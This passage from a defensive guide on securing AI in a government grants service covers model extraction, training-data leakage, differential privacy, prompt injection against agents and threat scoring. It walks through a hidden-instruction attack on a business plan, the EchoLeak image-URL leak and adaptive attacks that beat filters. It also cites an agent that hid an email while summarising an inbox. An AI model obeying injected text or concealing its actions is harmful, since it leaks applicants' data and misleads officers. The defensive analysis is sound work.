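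Hiding the score slows extraction. If the 20-field classifier returned only "check" or "don't check", the attacker could take one application of each kind and repeatedly test the midpoint between them. Twenty queries would locate one point on the boundary to within a millionth of the original gap. Twenty such points define the boundary, so the attack would take about 400 queries instead of 21. With a rate limit of 50 queries a day per login, 400 queries would take eight days with one login, or one day with eight.

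Grant applicants never see a score and cannot set every field freely, so they are very unlikely to be able to extract the model through the public form. A likelier weak point is an internal screen where staff can enter test values and see an exact score. Twenty-one queries would look like an ordinary morning's work, so no sensible rate limit would stop them. The department can show staff a broad band, such as "low" or "high", and keep exact scores for the few people who need them.

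### Stealing the weights

Someone who can read the weights file can copy the model without querying it. A small fraud classifier may fit in an email attachment, but a language model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so a limit on outgoing traffic has some chance of catching the copy.

Model theft calls for the usual controls: letting only a few accounts read the model file, logging every access, and encrypting stored copies, including backups. Encryption does not stop an administrator whose account can decrypt the file. A thief would have almost no use for the grants classifier except to practise evading it or to probe it for past applicants' data.

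### What a model can reveal about the people in its training data

Membership inference works because models usually fit their training examples slightly better than new ones. The attacker measures the model's error on a person's record and compares it with the error of similar models trained without that record. An unusually low error suggests that the record was in the training data.

Membership inference attacks work on language models, but only weakly. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested one of the strongest versions on models with up to 1 billion weights. In practical settings, the attack scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attacker also has to train many comparison models. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language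 Models* (Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods often identify text as training data when it was not.

Small classifiers trained for too long on few records can leak more, so the grants team should not assume from the language-model results that its own classifier is safe. The harm depends on which records the model was trained on. Revealing that a firm once applied for a grant is mildly embarrassing, but if the department trained a model only on confirmed fraud cases, revealing that a firm was in the training data would amount to accusing it of fraud.

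Model inversion uses a model's output to infer an unknown input. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) studied a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, from patients' age, medical history and genes. An attacker who knew a patient's dose and some basic details could run the model with each possible genetic marker and see which fitted best. Some of what this reveals follows from general medical facts that also hold for patients outside the training data, so removing one person's record gives that person little protection.

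Language models can also repeat passages from their training text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial models to continue the opening of the first Harry Potter book. They recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. In most of their experiments on other books, they recovered 10% or less. They tested the models in August and September 2025, and vendors have since replaced those models.

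These percentages are a poor guide to how much of a case archive would leak, because a famous book appears in training data many times, while a grant applicant's letter might appear once. Larger models leak more, however. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the extraction rate for *The Great Gatsby* rose from 1.21% in a model with 7 billion weights to 20.91% in one with 70 billion. The paper also found that models reproduced some passages with only a few characters changed, which a search for exact copies would miss.

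If the grants department fine-tunes a language model on its case files, it can test for memorisation by adding invented applicants with unique bank details to the training data. If the trained model can complete those details, it may also complete those of real applicants. Removing duplicate files and redacting account numbers before training are easy precautions, though a redacted file can still identify someone whose circumstances are unusual.

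### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn from a result about one person's record. Let M be a process with some randomness in it, such as publishing a table or training a model. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

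A small ε means that the result would have been nearly as likely without the record. The bound on an attacker follows from Bayes' rule. Someone who starts out 50% sure that a firm's record is in the data has odds of 1 to 1. Seeing the result can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. For ε = 1 the odds become at most 2.718 to 1, and

2.718 / (1 + 2.718) ≈ 73%

An attacker who starts at 10% can reach at most about 23%. This limit holds whatever the attacker's method or computing power, but it weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 3, an attacker who starts at 50% can reach 95%.

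The unit of protection is easy to get wrong. If ε = 1 covers one application and a firm has made three, the firm as a whole has ε = 3. Retraining weakens protection in the same way. A record that contributes to five yearly classifiers, each with ε = 1, has a combined ε of 5, which raises the bound to over 99%.

To publish a count, an agency can add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 1 the average error is about one person, which is negligible in a city of 10,000 but 10% of the count in a hamlet of ten. To train a model, developers usually cap each record's influence on each training step and add noise to the total. This version of the differential privacy guarantee includes a second number, δ, which is a very small allowance for exceeding the ε limit.

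The US Census Bureau applied differential privacy to the 2020 census. It adjusted the noise so that, in places with at least 500 people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group would be within five percentage points of the original count at least 95% of the time. Figures for individual blocks were less accurate, and some blocks appeared to contain children but no adults. Even this accuracy required a total ε of 19.61 for the redistricting figures. At that value, an attacker who starts out 50% sure of a guess about someone could become up to 99.9999997% sure, so the bound provides no practical limit. Real attackers usually do much worse than the bound, but the bureau's protection depends more on that observation than on the guarantee.

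In the warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues simulated treatment with differentially private versions of the dosing model. At the settings that prevented the inversion attack, the worse dosing raised patients' risk of stroke, bleeding and death. Differential privacy would make a fraud classifier miss more fraud and send more honest applicants for extra checks. Accuracy tends to fall most for rare types of case because the added noise obscures them. The grants department could reasonably use differential privacy for statistics it publishes and rely on strict access controls for a classifier that never leaves its own systems.

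### Access and detection compared

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What the department might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | A way to add training records or change labels: the application form, a staff login, the public web or a model download site | Unexplained label changes; fraud among randomly checked low scores; a new classifier that disagrees with the old one on thoroughly investigated cases |
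| Model theft | Many queries with informative answers, or permission to read the weights | Unusual numbers or patterns of queries; a large outgoing file |
| Data leakage | Queries or a copy of the weights, and usually some knowledge of the person or text | Repeated attempts at similar prompts; planted records in the model's output |

A department can detect only some leakage attacks from its query logs. Ahmed and colleagues needed 5,179 scrambled versions of their request before GPT-4.1 complied, a volume that a monitoring system could easily spot, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first plain request. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run leakage attacks on their own computer, where the department has no logs. The department may first learn of such an attack when someone complains that their details have appeared online.

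The department has a better chance of stopping poisoning before it does harm, because corrupted records do not affect the classifier until it is next retrained. Before each new version goes live, the team can run it and its predecessor on the same investigated cases and look into every type of application that the new version treats more leniently. Those cases need to be kept out of the archive, where an attacker with a stolen staff login could change their labels too.

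## Judging prompt injection and attacks on AI agents, and the defences

An attacker needs access to a model's training data or files to plant a backdoor, but prompt injection requires only text that the model will read, and the public can send text to the grants service. Before ranking the hidden instructions on its STRIDE list, the team needs to know how often such attacks succeed, how much harm they can do and which defences work.

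### Why a language model cannot separate instructions from data

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. At each step it computes

P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

which is the probability of each possible next token, given all the tokens so far. The department's instructions and an applicant's business plan enter the same calculation. Developers train models to give the instructions priority. That training makes a model less likely to obey a command in a business plan, but does not rule it out.

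In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a command in SQL, the language most databases use, into a web form, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no such separate channel, and David C therefore called the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks.

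In direct injection, the attacker types instructions to the model, for example in a public chatbot on a tax website. The attacker gains something only if the chatbot can do or access more than its user can. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the instructions in a document that the model reads for someone else. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for a recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

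### An attack on the grants service, step by step

1. **A document enters.** A fraudster uploads a business plan containing hidden instructions. The malware scanner passes it because it contains only words.
2. **The model reads it.** The department's software puts the plan into a prompt, along with the standing instructions, the scheme rules and two past cases from similar firms.
3. **A tool acts.** The model's output includes a request to add a favourable note to the case file and another to email the two firms' accounts to the applicant. Both tools check that the request comes from the agent's account, which it does, and carry it out.
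4. **Harm results.** The fraudster receives two competitors' accounts, and a grants officer reads a false note and approves the award.

Nobody stole a password, and the logs show an authorised account writing to a registered applicant. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Five Eyes countries' cyber agencies published in May, includes a similar scenario. In that scenario, an attacker misuses a purchasing agent's excessive permissions to change contracts and approve payments, and the legitimate-looking logs delay detection.

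### How the agent's powers determine the harm

Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body, warn against combining three capabilities in one agent: access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports their advice to keep any one component from holding all three. The rule is mainly about data theft. An agent can also do harm without sending anything outside, as variations on the grants agent show:

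| Version of the agent | Reads untrusted text | Sees other people's data | Can act | Worst likely result of an injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers staff questions about published scheme rules | No | No | No | None, unless someone alters the rules |
| Summarises one application on an officer's screen | Yes | No | No | A misleading summary |
| Also writes to the case file | Yes | No | Yes | A false official record |
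| Also retrieves past cases and sends email | Yes | Yes | Yes | One firm's finances reach another |

An AI system's ability to act is easy to overlook. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's email and files. The British government had tried the product with 20,000 staff the previous year. An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email, which the employee did not have to open. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions inside and put confidential information into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would then contact that address to load the image, sending the information to the attacker.

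Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. The attack got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. Any feature that contacts an outside address belongs on the data flow diagram, including the ability to display a picture, which few teams would list among an agent's powers.

### Measured success rates

Published attack success rates range from below 1% to nearly 100%. Much of the spread comes from differences in the attacks and in how testers count attempts.

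In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The institute compared the best existing attack with new ones it developed with British government testers.

Two public competitions followed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people tried to make 22 models break set policies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most of the second competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Gray Swan, the security firm that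 ran the 2026 competition, also has a benchmark of very strong attacks, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from it.

| Test | Model | Setting | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AgentDojo | One per task | 11% with the best existing attack, 81% with the best new one |
| 2025 competition | Average of 22 models | Indirect attacks on agents | About 1.8 million, including direct attacks | 27.1% |
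| 2026 competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 scenarios | 19,600 | 8.5% |
| 2026 competition | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 scenarios | 12,000 | 0.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 4.5 | Very strong attacks | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |

The 2025 contest's 27.1% average success rate is not comparable with the 2026 contest's 3.2%, which is the share of all attempts that succeeded. The 2025 contest produced about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, so its 27.1% average must have been calculated differently.

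A supplier could truthfully quote any of three attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5, which appears twice in the table with very different results. The 0.5% rate includes every participant's failed attempts. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model, 2.5% of them worked on Opus 4.5. The strong attacks in the benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt.

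Attackers who can retry succeed more often. On the benchmark, the chance of at least one success rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% (1 − 0.953¹⁰) for ten and 99% for 100. The gap suggests that some scenarios resist persistent attackers much better than others. CAISI found that 25 attempts raised its average success rate from 57% to 80%.

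More capable models are not necessarily safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a difficult science test, but attacks on them succeeded 8.5% and 4.8% of the time, respectively. Across all 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between capability and resistance to attack, which could easily be due to chance. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

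Newer versions resist attacks better. In the replay test, 45% of attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Developers now report such tests in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's behaviour and risks. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as more robust than any of its earlier models on an outside benchmark for indirect injection. Vendors have since replaced every model in the table, so the grants department should ask for results on the version it is buying, including the kind of attack and the number of attempts.

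These rates don't predict how often attacks on the grants service would succeed. Participants in the 2026 competition knew more than an applicant would, because they saw the whole conversation before their text entered it and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But a gang that sent 200 applications, each with an independent 0.5% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of at least one success. It could improve those odds by first opening its own account with the same vendor, practising until some wording worked, and then using that wording in all 200 applications. On the Claude and GPT models, attacks that had worked once worked again at least half the time. An officer would still have to approve each award.

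### Filters, markers and training

The cheapest defences are meant to stop the model from following injected text. A filter is a second model that scans the input for suspicious instructions. Markers show the model where outside text begins and ends. In the sandbox test by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, markers cut the attack success rate from 80% to 15%. Developers can also train the model on example attacks so that it learns to ignore them.

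Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero. Some protect against jailbreaks, in which the users themselves try to get round a model's limits. These are the results for eight that target prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
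|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text to show the model which parts to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter the text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

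Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 people. On a selected subset of the tests, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded on every test.

The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their attacks on the filters used the filter's own confidence score as feedback. A grant applicant can't see this score, so a filter would probably do better against a lone fraudster than it does in the table, though a gang could get the score by buying the same filter. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

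Filters also flag honest text. If one wrongly flagged 1% of applications, staff would have 400 extra cases a year to check, which is manageable. Automatically refusing those applicants would be unacceptable in a service with a duty to everyone. Using filters to hinder attackers fits the general approach of NIST, the US standards institute. According to Digital Watch's *New NIST study reveals inherent weaknesses in AI defences*, NIST wants to make attacks harder and more expensive and does not expect to eliminate every weakness.

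### Separation by design

A different approach accepts that outside text may fool the model, and restricts what a fooled model can cause. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses two models and ordinary software:

1. A privileged model sees only the trusted request and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. A quarantined model reads the untrusted documents and extracts the information that the program needs. It has no tools.
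3. An interpreter, which is not a language model, runs the program. It tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against written rules.

Suppose the program for processing a grant application is "read the attachments, list the missing documents, email the applicant". Text in an attachment cannot add a step that opens another firm's file, because the program was complete before any model read the attachment. If the quarantined model returned a stranger's email address, the interpreter could trace the address to an untrusted document and block its use.

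The protection depends on the interpreter and its rules being correct, not on the model resisting the attack. However, an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without it. If the grants agent's completion rate also fell by seven percentage points, staff would have to handle 2,800 more applications a year. Someone also has to write and maintain the rules, and an officer who keeps getting requests to approve exceptions may start approving them without checking them.

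CaMeL protects the sequence of actions and the movement of data, but not the accuracy of what the quarantined model extracts. This matters to public bodies because hidden text can still make the model answer yes when it checks whether a plan meets a scheme's criteria. The agent would then recommend a fraudulent application while taking only permitted steps.

Simpler designs may be enough for an office with a narrow task. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes several, including one in which a separate copy of the model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer. In the grants service, one copy could read each attachment and label it "accounts", "identity document", "business plan" or "other". Ordinary software would then work out what was missing. An attacker could get a document misclassified, which a person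 could easily correct, but could not insert their own text into an email. However, the agent could no longer handle unusual requests.

None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested used this kind of design, so their results are not evidence against separation. David C favours the same general approach and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

### Least privilege, reversible actions and human approval

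Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task needs. Help Net Security quotes Rittenhouse and Johnson's principle as "The model is never the control". They would apply the user's existing permissions when the software retrieves data, so that records the user may not see never reach the prompt. Their most important rule is default-deny, under which software refuses every tool call that no written policy allows.

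David C passes on another rule, from a discussion on X, that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A grants applicant can add documents to their own application and check its status, so under this rule an agent reading the application should be able to do no more than that. It could not write to the official case file, but the department's software could show its output to officers in a separate box labelled as unverified.

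The department might restrict the agent's email tool to the address on the application, but in a fraudulent application that address belongs to the attacker. The tool therefore also needs a limit on content, such as fixed letters with a tick-box for each missing document. Preventing the agent from retrieving other firms' cases would also stop it from disclosing them.

Some actions are easier to undo than others. Staff can remove a false case note if the system keeps earlier versions, although an officer may already have relied on it. Staff cannot recall an email once it has been sent. The department could hold outgoing messages for an hour so that staff had time to stop a batch, but this would only help if someone was checking for problems.

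Human approval works best when the official can judge an action quickly. If a third of the 160 daily applications lacked a document, an officer who spent a minute checking each of the 53 emails would need less than an hour a day. Approving a recommendation properly takes much longer because the officer has to read the application, which uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

One scenario in the competition had an agent hide an important email from its user and then give a normal-looking summary of the inbox. An agent's own description of what it is about to do is therefore not reliable enough for the approval screen. The screen should show the grants officer the exact recipient, text and attachments, taken from the tool call by ordinary software.

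A refused tool call is also useful evidence, because attackers often need several tries and the department's software can identify which application was in the prompt when the agent attempted the forbidden call. Alerts for subtler changes in behaviour take longer to set up. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend collecting at least 30 days of normal activity before tuning them, and the agent will be running without tuned alerts during that time.

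### The Five Eyes guidance and OWASP's lists

The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which share intelligence. Their cyber agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories, shown here with examples from the grants service:

| Category | What it covers | Grants example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Too much access; stolen or forged agent identities | The agent's account can open all case files, although it handles one at a time |
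| Design and configuration | Unvetted components; outdated permission checks; poor separation between systems | The email tool checks permissions once at start-up, so it misses a later withdrawal |
| Behaviour | Unintended shortcuts, deception or manipulation by an attacker | To clear a backlog, the agent recommends rejecting incomplete applications instead of asking for documents |
| Structural | Failures that spread between connected agents, tools and data | A false case note enters the retrieval store and influences later recommendations |
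| Accountability | Difficulty in tracing why something happened | A rejected firm appeals, and nobody can tell which rule or past case the agent relied on |

The backlog example does not depend on an attacker. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate drew attention to an OpenAI test in which models taking a cyber skills benchmark accessed Hugging Face, an outside platform used by AI researchers. OpenAI had asked the models to show their full hacking ability, so the case is weak evidence of what an office agent would do, but it is still a reason to restrict an agent's network connections even where an attack seems unlikely.

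The agencies mainly advise introducing agents gradually, never giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They recommend short-lived credentials, a permission check for every request, logs that the agent cannot alter and a way to return to an earlier version. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

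The guidance contains dozens of such practices and gives little help in choosing between them. Two of the weaker ones are using a second agent to check tasks against policy and using redundant agents to check each other's outputs. In the 2026 competition, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One family of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Two agents that read the same poisoned document are therefore likely to both fail, and a check by ordinary software is more independent.

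For threat modelling, the agencies point to lists published by OWASP, a non-profit software security organisation. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models ranks prompt injection first. It also includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, and "unbounded consumption", which covers attacks that run up the department's bill.

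OWASP's 2026 list for agents starts with goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do. Two later entries are easy to miss with STRIDE. "Memory and context poisoning" covers false information that an agent stores and reuses, and "human-agent trust exploitation" covers cases where an officer approves whatever the agent recommends. The grants team can use this list and the language-model list to check its STRIDE table for gaps, but the order of the entries does not reflect the risks to any particular service. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners caution that the language-model list may not cover attacks unique to agents.

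### The Australian guidance on agent software

A harness is the software around a model that assembles its prompts, runs its tools and keeps its records. In September 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) issued guidance on how harnesses affect security, governance and operational risk (*ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*). iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the agency urges organisations to put controls in the harness.

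The harness also affects how capable an agent is. In a July update on cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate noted that a good harness running mid-tier models can match the results of the best models. A security review that names only the model therefore leaves out much of what determines an agent's behaviour.

The grants department can apply default-deny and content limits itself, because it owns the software that builds the prompts and the two tools that act on the output. A department that buys a complete agent product may control neither the software nor the tools. It would have to negotiate for a list of the agent's permissions, the ability to turn tools off and access to the logs. An update to the harness could also give the agent new powers without any change to the model, so the department should revisit the threat model when the harness is updated.

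### Low-risk tasks or wider use

On a plain reading, the Five Eyes advice rules out the grants agent as designed. The agent reads firms' bank details and influences who receives public money, so its work is sensitive and not low-risk. Some agents already in government would fail the same test, including those that help the US Department of Veterans Affairs collect patient information, although two American agencies co-wrote the guidance. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified in September, still includes the restriction.

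Caution is well justified because no filter or training method reliably stops prompt injection, successful attacks can be invisible to the user, and a public service may process thousands of outside documents a week.

However, a strict limit makes applicants wait longer, and staff who have no approved tool may paste case files into a chatbot the department does not control. The agencies also seem to expect some organisations to go further than they advise. They note that agents already support mission-critical work, and for high-stakes actions they recommend both human approval and agreement between several agents, which would be unnecessary if every organisation kept to low-risk tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the British centre as encouraging "responsible, thoughtful, and scalable adoption" that starts with tightly bounded pilots.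 The centre's condition is that an organisation must be able to understand, monitor and contain what an agent does.

Much of the disagreement comes from calling a whole agent "low-risk". The agencies also recommend classifying individual actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which is more useful. David C suggests testing each tool by assuming the attacker has direct access to it and considering the worst that could happen. Letting applicants send themselves a standard letter about missing documents would do little harm, but letting them search other firms' files or write their own case notes would cause a scandal for the department.

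By that test, the grants department could reasonably let the agent sort attachments and prepare standard letters, even though the documents are sensitive. This goes further than the Five Eyes agencies advise, so a named official should explicitly accept the risk. The department should remove the agent's access to past cases and its freedom to compose emails.

The agent's recommendation is harder to make safe, because an attacker can influence it without special access and separation by design does not protect it. An officer who has read the application can use the recommendation as a second opinion, but a busy officer may not have read the application. The department should therefore withhold the recommendation until the officer has recorded a decision.

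## Scoring and ranking the threats

The grants team now has a long list of threats and a rough idea of how feasible each one is. It cannot deal with them all at once, so it has to rank them. Some ranking schemes are lookup tables that anyone can use in a minute, while others estimate a threat's annual cost. Two schemes can rank the same threat very differently.

### Severity tables

A severity table, or "bug bar", lists types of flaw and gives each a fixed rating. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced one for AI. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) had already described nine attacks on machine learning to help engineers sort reports of flaws, and their list now refers readers to the newer table for ratings. These are some of the current entries from Microsoft:

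| Flaw | Rating |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection that steals another user's data or acts on their behalf, without the user doing anything | Critical |
| The same, but the user has to click something | Important |
| Copying a model whose weights are confidential | Critical |
| Reconstructing confidential training records | Important |
| Working out whether a confidential record was in the training data | Moderate |
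| Extracting the system prompt | Not a vulnerability |

If hidden instructions make the grants agent email one firm's accounts to another, the flaw is Critical, because no officer has to click anything. The rating takes seconds to assign and leaves little to argue about. It can also settle a decision directly, as when Microsoft pays outside researchers only for Critical or Important flaws they find in its Copilot assistant.

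However, these ratings suit a company that sells models. Copying a confidential model ranks two levels above learning that someone's record helped to train it, but an office that handles disability claims might well reverse that order. Unfair treatment of a demographic group gets no severity rating, because Microsoft handles it separately as a content issue. Submitting a false claim worded to fool the fraud classifier doesn't fit the descriptions of Critical and Important flaws, because it involves neither stealing another user's data nor acting on anyone's behalf. A department can keep the format and write its own entries, such as one that rates a flaw Critical if it lets an outsider change the result of someone else's application.

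### DREAD

DREAD stands for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The rater scores a threat from 1 to 10 on each and takes the average. Michael Howard and David LeBlanc described the method in their book *Writing Secure Code* in the early 2000s. In a 2007 Microsoft blog post, LeBlanc showed what was wrong with the average. A well-known nuisance might score 1 for damage and 10 for everything else, while an obscure catastrophe might score 1 for discoverability and 10 for everything else. Both come to

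(1 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 5 = 8.2

Shostack + Friends Blog's *The DREAD Pirates* describes further problems. Nothing defined the difference between a 6 and a 7, yet a team might fix everything above 6.5 and leave the rest. Discoverability could jump from 1 to 10 overnight if someone published the flaw. Microsoft also ranked flaws reported by outsiders differently, and the two rankings repeatedly conflicted, so it switched to bug bars. Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) warned that adding up numbers on undefined scales can make a judgement look like a calculation.

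Defining the scales helps teams score threats consistently. Shostack (2019), in *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, argued that any team with consistent DREAD scores must have added something to the original method, such as examples of what counts as a 3 or a 7. *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026), a course chapter, reports that companies and government bodies still use DREAD, and gives some examples. On its damage scale, disclosure of information is a 5, compromise of users' non-sensitive data is an 8 and destruction of the whole system is a 10. The first two levels overlap, and no level covers a wrong decision about someone's grant.

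LeBlanc proposed a fix that rates each factor only as low (1), medium (2) or high (3). Severity is the damage rating, plus 2 if reproducibility and affected users total more than 4, or plus 1 if they total 4. Exploitability and discoverability then add between 0 and 4 points for urgency, so the maximum score is 9.

Suppose the grants team rates hidden instructions high for damage, low for reproducibility and medium for affected users, which gives a severity of 3. Hidden instructions are also easy to try and widely known, which adds 4 points for urgency and brings the total to 7. Corrupted training labels might rate high on the first three factors, for a severity of 5. If their exploitability is medium and their discoverability is low, they get no points for urgency and the total stays at 5. LeBlanc said Microsoft was making little use of this version, and warned readers not to apply it without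 thinking.

### Likelihood times impact

Many risk registers rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings, as Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz do in the second STRIDE-AI. A likelihood of 1 means that an attack needs large resources and has no public tools, and 5 means that almost anyone can carry it out with automated tools. An impact of 1 means a negligible loss of quality, and 5 means a catastrophe such as a leak of personal data.

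| Score | Rating | Combinations, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 25 | Critical | 3 |
| 12 to 19 | High | 5 |
| 6 to 11 | Medium | 7 |
| 1 to 5 | Low | 10 |

Multiplying likelihood by impact gives a rare disaster (2 × 5) and a frequent nuisance (5 × 2) the same score of 10, although a department would manage them differently. It can budget for a weekly nuisance, but a leak of every applicant's bank details would overwhelm it, even though such a leak might never happen.

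Multiplying the ratings can also put threats in the wrong order, because the ratings are ranks, not quantities. Suppose each step up the likelihood scale means a threat is ten times more frequent, and each step up the impact scale means ten times the loss. A threat rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact then has ten times the expected loss of one rated 3 for likelihood and 2 for impact. But the first scores 5, which is Low, and the second scores 6, which is Medium.

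With these cut-offs, a threat rated 1 for likelihood can never be more than Low, whatever its impact. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz give the poisoning of a model's weights as an example of likelihood 1. A backdoor planted this way in a model that decides who gets paid would therefore be rated Low.

The meaning of "likelihood" can also shift during an assessment. In the sandbox test of their chatbot, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz first scored indirect prompt injection at 4 × 5 = 20, or Critical. After they added defences, the success rate across all types of attack fell to 15%, and they lowered the score to 2 × 5 = 10, or Medium. The chance that a single attempt would work had fallen, but the likelihood scale describes the attackers' tools and expertise, which had not changed.

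That chance is a poor guide when attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 15% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 56% after five attempts and 80% after ten. With 200 attempts, at least one success is almost certain, so the likelihood rating should be 5 and the score 25. Real attempts are seldom fully independent, as Gray Swan's benchmark showed, but a rating of 2 is still hard to defend for a service that a gang can approach under 200 names. The department can avoid underrating the threat by defining likelihood as the chance that any attacker succeeds at least once in a year.

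### How far raters agree

The criticism that DREAD is inconsistent is based on practitioners' experience, since neither LeBlanc nor Shostack gives a measurement. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that their scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement and that different raters could disagree, and they plan a study with several assessors.

On this scale, two sensible people whose ratings differ by one step will often put the same threat in different categories. For a threat with an impact of 5, likelihood ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce Low, Medium, High and Critical.

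A department can check in an afternoon how consistently its staff score threats. Two people score the same ten threats separately and compare the categories they chose. Where they differ, they write an example that would settle the disagreement and add it to the scale. If they discuss the threats first, they will agree more, but the department will learn less about the scale.

### Automated scoring with FRAME

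Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, automate the ranking of attacks on a model. Someone who knows the system, but need not know about adversarial machine learning, answers a questionnaire about it with one type of attacker in mind. A language model rewords the questions to fit the system. The software then calculates, for each attack,

score = 10 × feasibility × success rate × impact

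with a maximum of 10. Feasibility depends on how far the attacker has what the attack needs, such as a way to alter the training data. The success rate comes from published experiments on similar systems. Impact comes from the owner's answers about how much harm each kind of failure would do. If an attack can work both digitally and physically, the software combines the two likelihoods.

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems, including an email malware filter and a model that ranks product reviews. Three experts rated its overall accuracy 9 out of 10 on average. For the top five attacks on each system, their average ratings were 9.2 for the accuracy of the scores and 8.9 for relevance. People who worked on the systems also agreed with the rankings.

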